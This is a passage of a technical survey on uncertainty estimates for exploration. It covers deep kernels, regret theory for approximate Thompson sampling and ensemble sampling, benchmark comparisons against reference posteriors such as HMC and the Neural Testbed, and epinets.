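Caron and colleagues suggest that using few inducing points keeps a variational deep kernel from becoming overconfident, which looks like a remedy that needs even less computation. They fitted six models to 100 points in one dimension: an exact GP, an exact deep kernel, a variational version of each with 20 inducing points, a variational deep kernel with a bi-Lipschitz network, and an ensemble of five networks. They judged the exact GP, the variational GP and the variational deep kernel to be the best. The variational deep kernel covered the data better than the exact deep kernel.

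Using fewer inducing points could plausibly widen the intervals, because the variational variance retains whatever prior variance the points leave unexplained. But inducing points alone are not enough. The full-batch models that Ober and colleagues trained on their three larger data sets had 1,000 inducing points and still overfitted. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also note that, with enough inducing points, the variational objective approaches the exact marginal likelihood, which favors collapse. If a small number helps, it may be because the approximation is poor, and the benefit would then fade as the user added points to improve it.

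The comparison is weak evidence because it is one plot of one data set, with no coverage percentages. Coverage of a single function can be anything from 0 to 100% even for an exact GP, and Ober and colleagues found that deep kernels trained from different random starts gave very different fits, so another start might reverse the ranking. The data set also has only one input dimension, where a deep kernel can help least. Caron and colleagues used the bi-Lipschitz version for their reinforcement-learning experiments, in which the deep kernel explored about as well as the GP.

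### Bayesian last layers and tests in exploration

A Bayesian last layer is a deep kernel with a linear kernel on top. The prediction is $w^\top\phi(x)$, where the network supplies $m$ features $\phi(x)$ and only the weights $w$ have a posterior. This posterior is fast to update but has only $m$ directions of uncertainty. After $m$ noise-free observations with linearly independent features, the variance is zero everywhere, even at inputs far from the data. With a squared-exponential kernel on the same features, the variance would stay positive wherever the features differed from those already observed.

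Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training*, train such a model on a variational lower bound instead of the exact marginal likelihood. They describe training on the exact likelihood as computationally demanding, often unstable and prone to distorting the features. They prove that the optimum of their bound is the exact posterior over $w$, though, as with any deep kernel, only for fixed features. They also found that restarting the network from fresh random weights often helped exploration, possibly because each restart draws a new feature map, so inputs merged in one round can separate in the next. In their searches the model matched well-tuned GPs on standard benchmarks.

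Recent tests show that a variance computed from learned features can still mislead. Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, report that on one materials task, final regret rose from 0.88 to 6.13 when a network-based surrogate explored using its own Bayesian-regression standard deviation instead of simply picking the best prediction. *probly* (2026) compares active-learning scores, which are higher when a model learns faster from the labels it requests. It includes two single-network methods that measure distance in feature space without a GP, called DUQ and DDU. The scores below are for choosing by epistemic uncertainty, except that DUQ's CIFAR-10 score is for choosing by total uncertainty, which includes noise:

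| | OpenML data set 6 | OpenML data set 156 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| DUQ | 0.202 | 0.803 | 0.824 |
| DDU | 0.943 | 0.693 | 0.814 |

All three methods beat random choice on the images, and all three did worse than random on the second data set. The ensemble did best on two of the three data sets, but DUQ beat it on the second. A score of 0.202 is so low that DUQ may have failed to train there. These are classification tasks, so the results are weak evidence about the size of a GP's error bars in regression, but they show that the ranking from learned features can be good on one data set and worse than random on another.

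## Theory: how much posterior error exploration can tolerate

Ensembles, variational GPs and deep kernels all depart from the exact posterior, and some departures harm exploration more than others. Regret theorems show which ones matter for methods that act on a randomly sampled model, such as Thompson sampling. The sampled model must be optimistic about the best option often enough, and the range of sampled models must narrow as data arrive. An approximation that meets these conditions can get much of the rest of the posterior wrong and still learn, while one with almost perfect coverage can fail however much data it collects.

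### Optimism and shrinking width

Most of these theorems concern the linear bandit. Each action is a $d$-dimensional feature vector $x$ with length at most 1, and its reward is $x^\top\theta^*$ plus noise, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown weight vector. Ridge regression on the data so far gives an estimate $\hat\theta$ and a matrix $V = \lambda I + \sum_s x_s x_s^\top$, which grows in the directions that the search has measured. This is equivalent to GP regression with a linear kernel. If the noise variance is 1, the GP's posterior standard deviation at $x$ is $s(x) = \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$.

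At step $t$ the algorithm samples weights $\theta_t$ by some method and takes the action $X_t$ that looks best under them. The sample is optimistic if its best predicted reward is at least as high as the best true reward, $x_*^\top\theta^*$. Suppose that it is, and that the predictions of both $\theta_t$ and $\theta^*$ lie within $b$ posterior standard deviations of the estimate for every action. Then

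$$x_*^\top\theta^* - X_t^\top\theta^* \;\le\; X_t^\top\theta_t - X_t^\top\theta^* \;\le\; 2b\,s(X_t).$$

As in the argument for the UCB rule, the loss is at most the width of the band at the action taken. A large loss is therefore possible only where the model is still uncertain, and measuring there reduces that uncertainty. Over $T$ steps, the sum of $s(X_t)$ grows only like $\sqrt{dT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

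Steps where the sample is not optimistic need a separate argument, which *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) provides by extending earlier work on Thompson sampling. It assumes that, whatever has happened so far, each sample has probability at least $p$ of being both optimistic and within the $b$-wide region, and that all the samples and the truth stay in that region with high probability. The regret is then at most of order $(b/p)\sqrt{dT}$. This bound applies to any sampling distribution that meets these conditions, so the samples need not follow the posterior. Halving $p$ doubles the bound, and the bound gives no guarantee if $p$ can fall to zero.

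### A small error that lasts forever

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that an arbitrarily small constant error in the posterior can make regret grow linearly with time, even with only two options, or arms.

Suppose an agent's prior for the mean reward of arm 2 is $N(0,1)$, and its prior for arm 1's advantage over arm 2 is $N(-1.28, 1)$, independent of arm 2's mean. The agent therefore gives arm 2 a 90% chance of being better, but arm 1 is actually better by 0.5. Suppose the posterior is approximated by deleting every possibility in which arm 1 is better and scaling up the rest by $1/0.9$. The KL divergence of this approximation from the posterior is $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.105 nats.

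Every sample from the approximation favours arm 2, so the agent always picks it. Its rewards give information about arm 2's mean but none about arm 1's advantage. The exact posterior probability that arm 2 is better therefore stays at 90%, the error stays at 0.105 nats, and the agent loses 0.5 at every step. Exact Thompson sampling would pick arm 1 with 10% probability at each step until it first did so, which would take 10 steps on average.

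Good coverage does not prevent this. If the prior gives arm 2 a 99.5% chance of being better, the same construction has an error of only 0.005 nats, small enough to keep a variational GP's error bars close to the exact ones. The approximation's 95% intervals contain the truth at least 94.5% of the time on average over the prior, yet the agent never tries arm 1. Because arm 1 is seldom better, the agent loses only about 0.0016 per step on average over the prior, compared with 0.047 in the 90% version. In a search with 100 experiments, linear regret with such a small slope may matter less than other errors.

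The opposite error causes too much exploration. Suppose the posterior makes it almost certain that arm 1 is better, but the approximation still gives arm 2 a 10% chance. The agent then picks the worse arm 10% of the time forever. KL(approximation ‖ posterior) is very large, because the approximation puts weight on something the posterior almost excludes, but KL(posterior ‖ approximation) is only 0.105 nats. Which divergence an inference method keeps small therefore affects whether it allows too much or too little exploration. Variational inference minimises KL(approximation ‖ posterior), so it tends to explore too little.

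### Forced exploration

Phan and colleagues also give a remedy for too little exploration. At step $t$ the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with probability $p_t$, and otherwise samples from the approximation. The probabilities must shrink to zero but add up to infinity, as they do when $p_t = 1/t$. Over 10,000 steps this schedule results in about 10 random choices.

The random choices measure every arm repeatedly, so the exact posterior eventually concentrates on the best one. An approximation with bounded error must then favor that arm too. In the two-armed example, suppose the posterior probability that arm 2 is better has fallen to 1%. Always picking arm 2 would then be an error of 4.6 nats. With an error of at most 0.105 nats, the agent can pick arm 2 at most about 8% of the time, and at most about 2% once the posterior probability has fallen to 0.01%.

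The theorem holds for any constant bound on the error, however large, but it guarantees only that the average loss per step goes to zero, not how fast. It also assumes either bounded mean rewards or independent Gaussian priors. The example's correlated prior doesn't meet these conditions, but the same reasoning works because each forced choice of arm 1 measures its mean directly. Forced exploration doesn't help an agent that explores too much, since its posterior is already right. It is also little practical help when there are far more options than steps, as in a search through a million molecules.

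Phan and colleagues simulated a two-armed bandit in which one agent sampled from the exact posterior and another from a posterior with every standard deviation multiplied by 0.3. The arms had mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The prior wrongly favoured the worse arm, giving it a mean of 0.9 and the better arm a mean of 0.1, both with standard deviations of 0.5. The two posteriors rank the arms by uncertainty in the same order, but the agent using the narrower one mostly committed to the worse arm and had higher regret over 100 steps.

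Once the agent knows the worse arm's mean, exact sampling has about a 21% chance of trying the better arm at each step, and narrow sampling has about a 0.4% chance. With narrow sampling, about two thirds of 100-step searches would never try the better arm. A uniformly narrow posterior delays the discovery for a long time, while the truncated posterior in the earlier example prevents it altogether.

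Forced exploration lowered the regret of the narrow agent and of a two-member ensemble. In a larger problem with 50 arms and 3,000 steps, about 250 forced steps also lowered the regret of a five-member ensemble and of a variational approximation that ignores correlations. Forced exploration did not help an agent whose standard deviations were 4.5 times too large. Phan and colleagues also let each approximation choose arms using a posterior updated on data that exact Thompson sampling had collected. Regret then fell significantly for the methods that explored too little, so the data they had collected themselves caused much of their poor performance.

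### How many members make optimism likely

An ensemble replaces the sampling distribution with $M$ fixed functions, so it can be optimistic only if one of those functions is. Suppose optimism about some input requires a value at least one posterior standard deviation above the mean. A posterior draw is that high with probability 15.9%, so $M$ independent draws all fall short with probability $0.841^M$. That probability is 42% for 5 members, 18% for 10 and 0.6% for 30.

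The same must hold in every direction that might contain the best option. With 30 members and 100 independent directions, the chance that at least one direction has no member that high is 43%. With 5 members and 10 directions, it is 99.6%. The number of members needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of directions. In a $d$-dimensional linear model, the number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with $d$, so the ensemble must grow roughly in proportion to $d$.

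Widening the spread takes much less computation than adding members. If optimism requires a value two standard deviations above the mean, all five members fall short 89% of the time. Doubling every member's deviation from the mean reduces this to 42%, which would take about 38 members without widening. The overconfident random-feature ensemble described earlier has a standard deviation only 18% of the GP's, so a member would have to be 5.7 ensemble standard deviations above the mean to reach one GP standard deviation. The chance of that is less than one in 100 million per member.

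Thompson sampling draws a new function at every step, while a stored ensemble keeps using the same ones. In the two-armed example, suppose each of five members starts as a draw from the prior, with a 90% chance of favouring arm 2. Measuring arm 2 changes a member's value for that arm but not its value for arm 1's advantage. There is a $0.9^5$, or 59%, chance that no member favours arm 1 at the start, in which case the ensemble never tries it. With 30 stored members, the chance is 4%. Thompson sampling has the same 4% chance of missing arm 1 over 30 steps, but that chance keeps shrinking with more steps.

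Retraining every network from new random weights after each observation gives something close to new draws, which may partly explain why Brunzema and colleagues found that such restarts often helped exploration. Retraining takes much more computation than updating stored networks, and avoiding that computation is the main reason to store an ensemble.

### Ensemble sampling and its guarantees

Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, proposed the standard algorithm for exploring with a stored ensemble. It starts with $M$ models drawn from the prior. At each step it picks one model at random, takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that model, and observes the reward. It then updates every model on that reward plus a random perturbation drawn separately for each model. For a linear model, this algorithm is the randomised-prior procedure described earlier.

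If the actions are fixed in advance, each ensemble member is an exact and independent sample from the posterior. However, the algorithm's choice of actions depends on the members' past perturbations. Those perturbations therefore affect both the models and the data the models learn from, so the independence argument fails.

Lu and Van Roy claimed that the regret of ensemble sampling stays close to that of Thompson sampling if the number of members grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. In *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022) found a mistake in the last step of the proof. That step compares the ensemble's actions with those Thompson sampling would take given the same data, and treats the regret of the latter as the regret of Thompson sampling. But an agent that used Thompson sampling throughout would have collected different data. According to Qin and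 colleagues, Phan and colleagues inherited the mistake when they applied their theorem to ensemble sampling.

Qin and colleagues call their own regret analysis the first rigorous one. For a linear bandit with $K$ actions, Gaussian noise and weights drawn from a Gaussian prior, they prove that the average regret over the prior satisfies

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \le \iota\sqrt{dT\,H(A_*)} + \eta\, T\sqrt{\frac{K\log(6TM)}{M}} .$$

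Here $H(A_*)$ is the entropy of the best action under the prior, and $\iota$ and $\eta$ depend on the scale of the rewards and the noise. The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the second accounts for the error from having only $M$ members. The second term is no larger than the first when the ensemble has at least about $KT/d$ members. For 100 actions, 10 dimensions and 1,000 steps, that is about 10,000 members, enough to use a new member at every step.

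This proof requires the ensemble's choices to match the posterior. It follows from a more general bound for any algorithm, which sums over all steps a distance between the algorithm's distribution over actions and the posterior distribution of the best action. A constant mismatch therefore adds a constant amount to the bound at each step, consistent with the linear regret that Phan and colleagues found. An optimism proof avoids this accumulation because it does not depend on comparing the samples with the posterior.

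Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári used an argument based on optimism to show that far fewer members are enough. Their algorithm keeps the ridge estimate $\hat\theta$ and $m$ perturbation vectors, which start out random and change by a random amount with each observation. At each step it picks a perturbation at random, multiplies it by a random sign and a scale factor, adds it to $\hat\theta$ and takes the best action for the resulting weights. The analysis assumes that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and that the actions and the true weights have length at most 1. With about $d\log T$ members, regret is at most of order $(d\log T)^{5/2}\sqrt T$ with high probability, even if there are infinitely many actions.

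*Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, February 2026) improved the regret bound to order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms, which matches the known rate for Thompson sampling. It used Gaussian perturbations and no longer needed the random sign. The proof follows the members' perturbations along one direction at a time. The actions determine the weight of each new random number in that direction, but each number is independent of its weight. The running totals therefore behave like independent Brownian motions (continuous random walks) read at times that the actions determine. The proof must then show that enough of these walks are high at every such time, in all directions at once.

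The same paper proves that a very small ensemble can fail because its covariance has low rank. If the actions fill the unit ball and $m \le d/2$, there are true weights for which, with probability at least one half, the regret is at least $T/4$ at every horizon $T$. Each member's best action points along its weights, and updating on the reward only adds multiples of directions already present. All actions therefore stay in the space spanned by the members' $m$ random starting vectors, and the rewards give no information about directions outside it.

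*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, September 2026) reduced the sufficient ensemble size by combining stored members with occasional new draws. The algorithm replaces all the perturbations whenever the accumulated information, measured by $V$, has more than doubled in some direction. With $d = 30$, 10,000 steps and $\lambda = 80$, this can happen at most 71 times. The proof then has to control the members only over a twofold change in $V$ between replacements, rather than over its growth during the whole search. This replaces the factor $\log T$ in the ensemble size with roughly $\log d + \log\log T$. The table gives each result's order of growth, with an example for $d = 10$, $K = 100$ and $T = 1{,}000$ that leaves out constant factors.

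| Analysis | Members | In the example | Regret, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | $KT/d$ | 10,000 | $\sqrt{dT}$, averaged over the prior |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | $d\log T$ | 69 | $d^{5/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | $d\log T$ | 69 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Hwang and Oh | $d\log d + d\log\log T$ | 42 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |

The constants are large. For $d = 10$, 1,000 steps and a 96% guarantee, the theorem from February 2026 requires about 230,000 members, so it doesn't cover any ensemble of practical size. Simulations suggest that the large constants are mostly artifacts of the proofs. In a test by Hwang and Oh with 30 dimensions and 10,000 steps, their algorithm with 178 members had regret comparable to that of the earlier algorithm with 553, and took 0.18 seconds instead of 0.26.

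The theorems also assume a spread far larger than the posterior's. In the same case, the February 2026 theorem sets each perturbation at 480 to 525 times the scale of a posterior draw. At that scale, a member only a fortieth of its own standard deviation above the centre reaches the edge of the confidence region, and the proof shows that at least a tenth of the members do so in every direction at every step. The guarantee therefore covers ensembles whose intervals are far too wide, but not overconfident ones. Janz and colleagues note that, unlike adding members, raising the noise level takes no extra computation.

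### Why exploration needs joint predictions

A model can also predict each outcome perfectly and still give an explorer too little information. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a coin whose probability of landing heads is unknown. One agent believes that this probability is 2/3 and that tosses are independent. Another believes that the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that it always lands heads. Both give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of $1/3^{10}$, or about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1/3.

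Wen and colleagues turn this into a bandit with $K$ arms. The agent knows that $K-1$ arms give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The last arm always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The best strategy is to try the last arm first and keep choosing it if the reward is 1. But the marginal prediction is 50% for every arm, so an agent that has only those predictions cannot tell which arm is worth trying. With 100 arms, picking at random takes 100 steps on average to reach the informative one.

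A joint prediction for two pulls of the same arm shows the difference, because the two outcomes always agree for the last arm but agree only half the time for a fair coin. The expected information gain from pulling the last arm is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, and from pulling any other arm it is zero. The marginal prediction gives the total uncertainty, but only the correlation between repeated outcomes shows how much of it is epistemic. An ensemble retains this correlation if the software keeps each member's predictions separate, but averaging them into one probability per arm discards it.

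Joint predictions matter even for an agent that only has to predict the next outcome. Wen and colleagues consider such an agent when it updates a summary of its data instead of rereading all of it. They prove that if its predictions stay close to optimal, the summary must retain nearly all the information in the data about future outcomes taken together. In the coin example, an agent that has stored only the number 2/3 cannot determine whether to keep it or change it to 1 after seeing heads.

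Wen and colleagues also prove that accurate joint predictions are sufficient in a bandit whose arms pay 0 or 1. The agent imagines $\tau$ outcomes for every arm, samples a set of success rates consistent with them under the prior, and picks the arm with the highest sampled rate. If the KL divergence from the exact joint prediction to the agent's is at most $\varepsilon$ on average at every step, then

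$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\log K} + \left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\right)T .$$

The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the other terms still grow linearly unless the predictions become both longer and more accurate. With 10 arms, reducing each linear term to 0.05 per step requires 20,000 imagined outcomes per arm and an error of at most 0.00125 nats for the whole set. The theorem therefore justifies aiming for joint accuracy but doesn't give a realistic target. The direction of the divergence also matters. The truncated posterior in the two-armed example has infinite error in the direction used here, because it rules out something that the exact posterior allows.

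Correlations between options matter when choosing several at once. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two films to a viewer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. Two of the available films each suit a different type, so without knowing the viewer's type, the service gives each a 50% chance of being enjoyed. Two others appeal moderately to both types, with a 62% chance each. Choosing by marginal predictions selects the two moderate films, and the viewer enjoys at least one of them 87% of the time. With the other pair, the viewer is almost certain to enjoy at least one. Wang and colleagues (2021) objected that marginal scores almost entirely determine joint scores in practice, a claim that has to be tested by experiment.

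### From linear bandits to deep networks

None of these theorems covers a trained deep ensemble. Qin and colleagues say their result extends directly to GP bandits with finitely many arms. They take this as a sign that ensemble sampling can also work with very wide networks, but leave the proof to future work. Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári expect their framework to extend to kernels and to networks in the tangent-kernel regime, but do not prove it. In the 2026 comparison by Janz and colleagues, the closest proven result is by Sun and colleagues (2025) and covers generalised linear models, where the outcome is a fixed nonlinear function of a linear score.

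The algorithms also differ. Ensemble sampling gives each member its own draw from the prior and its own noisy copy of the outcomes. Standard deep ensembles use neither and rely on random initial weights, which, as shown earlier, can leave the members disagreeing too little or not at all.

The dimension $d$ is also an obstacle, because the tangent-kernel description of a network has one feature per weight. A network with a million weights would therefore need more than 500,000 ensemble members if the lower bound applied. The actual requirement is probably smaller, since the bound assumes that every direction is available as an action and equally promising. A smooth function on a small set of candidates has far fewer directions that matter, but the linear theorems do not determine how many.

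Lu and Van Roy tested ensembles of neural networks in a bandit with 100 actions whose rewards came from a random network with 50 hidden units. Ensembles of moderate size had much lower regret than random exploration at a tuned rate or dropout sampling, which switches off random units. This is encouraging, but the members' starting weights came from the same distribution as the true network's weights, so the prior was correct.

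The theorems also concern agents that act on one sampled model, while Caron and colleagues added an expected-information-gain bonus to the reward. The two rules can respond very differently to the same error. In the two-armed example, the truncated posterior never favours arm 1, so Thompson sampling never tries it. But the posterior still leaves open how much worse arm 1 is, with a standard deviation of 0.84 instead of 1. Once the agent knows arm 2's mean, the information gain from arm 1 is about 0.27 nats with a noise variance of 1, compared with 0.35 under the exact posterior. A bonus with a weight above about 5.5 would make the agent try arm 1, compared with 3.7 under the exact posterior. A larger bonus can therefore overcome an error that permanently stops Thompson sampling from trying an option, provided that the members still disagree about that option.

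## Experiments that compare predictions with a reference posterior

The regret theorems do not extend to trained deep ensembles, so researchers have to measure how far an ensemble is from the posterior. Because a neural network's posterior has no closed form, they use substitutes for it. Some run a sampling method long enough to come close to the posterior for a given network and prior. Others generate synthetic data from a known random process. The exact posterior makes the best possible predictions on such data on average, so a better score means predictions closer to the posterior's.

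### Ensembles against long sampling runs

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats a network's weights as the position of a particle. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion over the posterior density in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position. In the long run the accepted positions are exact samples from the posterior, but each small step requires a pass through the whole data set.

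In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran this method on a 20-layer image network, which is tiny by current standards. They trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10 and drew 720 samples in three separate chains, which took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. They then measured how far the class probabilities from methods that need less computation were from the sampled ones. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over the classes, averaged over test images, so it is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap.

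| Method | Distance, ordinary images | Distance, corrupted images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (one chain against the other two) | 0.074 | 0.133 | 70.9% |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 0.099 | 0.194 | 76.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 0.115 | 0.220 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational approximation | 0.136 | 0.245 | 75.4% |
| Single network | 0.190 | 0.334 | 71.0% |

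The distance between chains is the error that remains in the reference itself, so it serves as a floor for the comparison. On ordinary images, the ensemble closed about two thirds of the gap between a single network and that floor. It came closer to the reference than the mean-field approximation, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. All four stochastic-gradient samplers in the study, which add noise to ordinary training steps, came slightly closer than the ensemble.

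Methods closer to the posterior were not necessarily better calibrated. On ordinary images, the ensemble and the mean-field approximation had the best calibration, while the sampled posterior was underconfident. On corrupted images, the ensemble was also about six percentage points more accurate than the sampled posterior. The quality of a posterior's predictions depends on its prior, so distance from the posterior measures how well a method approximates Bayesian inference, not how well it predicts.

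About 91% of the reference's predicted probabilities passed a standard check that compares variation between chains with variation within them, but some individual weights clearly failed it. The failures are less of a concern because Rügamer's analysis shows that very different weights can represent the same function. A bigger limitation for exploration is that the distance compares total predictions for one image at a time, so, like a coverage test on noisy outcomes, it does not check epistemic uncertainty separately.

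Results on smaller and newer problems are similar. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, found that an ensemble beat a simple variational approximation on a toy problem, though its means and standard deviations still differed clearly from those obtained by sampling. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared plain ensembles with ensembles whose members are themselves approximate posteriors. Once the ensembles were large enough, the plain ones did as well or better on familiar data. The Bayesian members improved results on unfamiliar data but made them somewhat worse on familiar data. Much of a search takes place in unfamiliar regions, so the extra width around each member may be more useful there than ordinary test scores suggest.

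### Uncertainty between clusters of data

An average over test images can hide a failure in one region of the input space. A sensible posterior is much less certain in the gap between two clusters of observations than at the clusters. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that two popular approximations cannot represent this extra uncertainty for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

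For dropout, which creates variation by switching off random units, the proof is short. Suppose the hidden weights are fixed and the output weights $w_i$ and bias $b$ vary independently. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\phi\big(a_i(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to neuron $i$, a linear function of $x$, and $\phi$ is the ReLU function. Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and grows quadratically on the other, so it is convex, and so is the sum. A convex function cannot bulge upward between two low points. With a mean-field approximation the hidden weights vary too, and the result is weaker: on certain lines, including those through the origin, the variance at a point between two others is at most the sum of theirs, provided the point is closer to the origin than either.

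With observations at $-2$ and 2, the GP from the earlier example has variance 0.0099 at each observation and 0.96 halfway between them. A one-layer mean-field network with the same variance at the observations can have a variance of at most 0.0198 at the halfway point, and a dropout network at most 0.0099. The expected information gain there would fall from 2.29 nats for the GP to at most 0.55 for the mean-field network and 0.34 for the dropout network.

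Foong and colleagues checked that the approximations cause the problem. On two clusters in a plane, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the GP that corresponds to an infinitely wide network gave almost identical predictions, and both were much less certain in the gap. Adding layers helps in principle, since they proved that a network with two hidden layers can represent any continuous mean and variance under either approximation. In practice, variational training did not find these solutions, and the standard deviations in the gap were often about ten times too small at every depth they tried. Even when they started training from weights that had the right uncertainty, the uncertainty in the gap disappeared, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

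Ensembles do not necessarily have this fault. The theorems assume that output weights vary independently, but an ensemble's weights do not, because each member is a complete network. Suppose three neurons output $\phi(x+1)$, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x-1)$. Output weights of 1, $-2$ and 1 make a tent that is 0 at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and peaks at 1 at $x = 0$. An ensemble of this network and its negative, with weights $-1$, 2 and $-1$, has a variance of 0 at $-1$ and 1 and a variance of 1 at 0. If the three weights had the same variances but were independent, the output variance would be 0 at $-1$, 1 at 0 and 8 at 1, so the prediction would be far more certain in the middle of the gap than at the observation at 1.

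This shows only that an ensemble can be uncertain in a gap. Training may still produce members that all cross the gap in the same way. The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether this happens. Wilson and Izmailov found that ensembles matched the reference in the gaps, while He and colleagues, who used a different reference posterior, found that ensembles were overconfident away from the data.

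### The Neural Testbed

Long sampling runs take too much computation to repeat over many data sets. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) avoids them by generating its own data. A random ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units assigns probabilities to two classes at each point in a plane. The program draws between 1 and 1,000 training inputs at random, samples their labels, trains each method, and scores its predictions against the true probabilities. It repeats this with new random networks and three levels of noise.

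The score is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the method's, for one input or for ten at once. For ten, a method must give a probability to the whole set of labels. With $M$ members or posterior samples, this is

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_{10}) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{10} p_m(y_t \mid x_t).$$

Suppose an ensemble has two members, which give label 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at each of ten neighbouring inputs. The ensemble's marginal prediction is 50% at every input, the same as for a single network that always predicts 50%. If all ten labels turn out to be 1, the ensemble gave that outcome a probability of 17%, for a log loss of 1.7 nats, while the single network gave it about 0.1%, for a loss of 6.9 nats. The ensemble does better because the disagreement between its members implies that most of the labels are probably the same.

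After tuning every method, Osband and colleagues got these results, where lower is better in every column:

| Method | Calibration error | Loss, one input | Loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
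| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A hypermodel is a network that generates the weights of other networks from random numbers. The prior functions are the fixed random networks described earlier. Methods that perform almost identically on single inputs differ clearly when evaluated jointly on ten, and the calibration error does not reflect this difference. For example, the ensemble with prior functions has the worst calibration error in the table but the second-best joint loss.

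The plain deep ensemble did essentially no better than a single network on joint predictions. Osband and colleagues tried ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 members and found that improvements beyond 10 were within the margin of error, so size was not the main problem. The prior functions helped most when there were few training points, and their advantage grew with the number of inputs predicted together. This pattern fits the argument for randomised priors and is the closest evidence on whether plain ensembles are too certain in unexplored regions. It suggests that they are too certain when data are scarce.

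The best-performing sampler took orders of magnitude more computation than the others. Deep kernels did worse than every method in the table, and Osband and colleagues left them out of the main comparison.

The testbed favours some methods by design. The networks that generate the data have the same form as the networks that learn from it, and tuning could match the scale of the prior functions to the generator. In a real search, the prior can't be tuned this way. Changing the generator's width and activation function left the ranking of methods on joint loss nearly the same, but could reverse rankings on marginal loss. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) later used the testbed for a method that turns a trained network into a GP, and describes the testbed as a "sanity check" made of small, artificial tasks, which seems fair.

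### Epinets

If an ensemble needs prior functions and many members, it becomes expensive for large networks. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, propose a small add-on called an epinet. The combined prediction is

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L\big(\phi(x), z\big) + \sigma^P\big(\phi(x), z\big),$$

where $\mu$ is an ordinary network, $\phi(x)$ is a set of features taken from it, and $z$ is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The network $\sigma^L$ is small and trainable, and $\sigma^P$ is a fixed random prior function. Each value of $z$ gives one complete function, so drawing a new $z$ is like picking another ensemble member. The large network has to run only once per input, however many values of $z$ the program tries, and training the epinet does not change the large network's features.

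For a linear model with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that the functions drawn this way approach exact posterior samples as the length of $z$ grows, if training adds suitable random noise to the outcomes. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and their experiments used the standard loss without that noise.

On the Neural Testbed, an epinet with 8 entries in $z$ and two hidden layers of 15 units had a much lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, adding an epinet with one hidden layer of 50 units to a frozen, already trained network barely changed the marginal predictions. The joint loss was again far below that of 100 separately trained networks, and the total number of parameters was still less than that of two networks.

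The ImageNet comparison used plain ensembles, which had done poorly on the testbed, so part of the epinet's advantage may come from its prior functions rather than its architecture. But on the testbed, the epinet also compared well with ensembles that had prior functions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports that epinets match large ensembles with a small fraction of the computation and that better joint scores correlate with better decisions.

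An epinet could in principle suffer from feature collapse, as a deep kernel does, because its input includes features from another network. The designs above partly guard against this. The testbed version received the raw input along with the features. The ImageNet version included small random networks that took the image directly as input, so the prior functions can still give different outputs for two images with the same features.

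### The dispute over joint scores

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, had argued against using joint log-likelihood, which is the same as the testbed's joint loss up to a constant, to score methods. In their regression experiments, the marginal predictions almost entirely determined the joint scores. They also pointed out that randomly chosen inputs usually lie far apart, so their outcomes are nearly uncorrelated and modelling the correlations well has little effect on the score.

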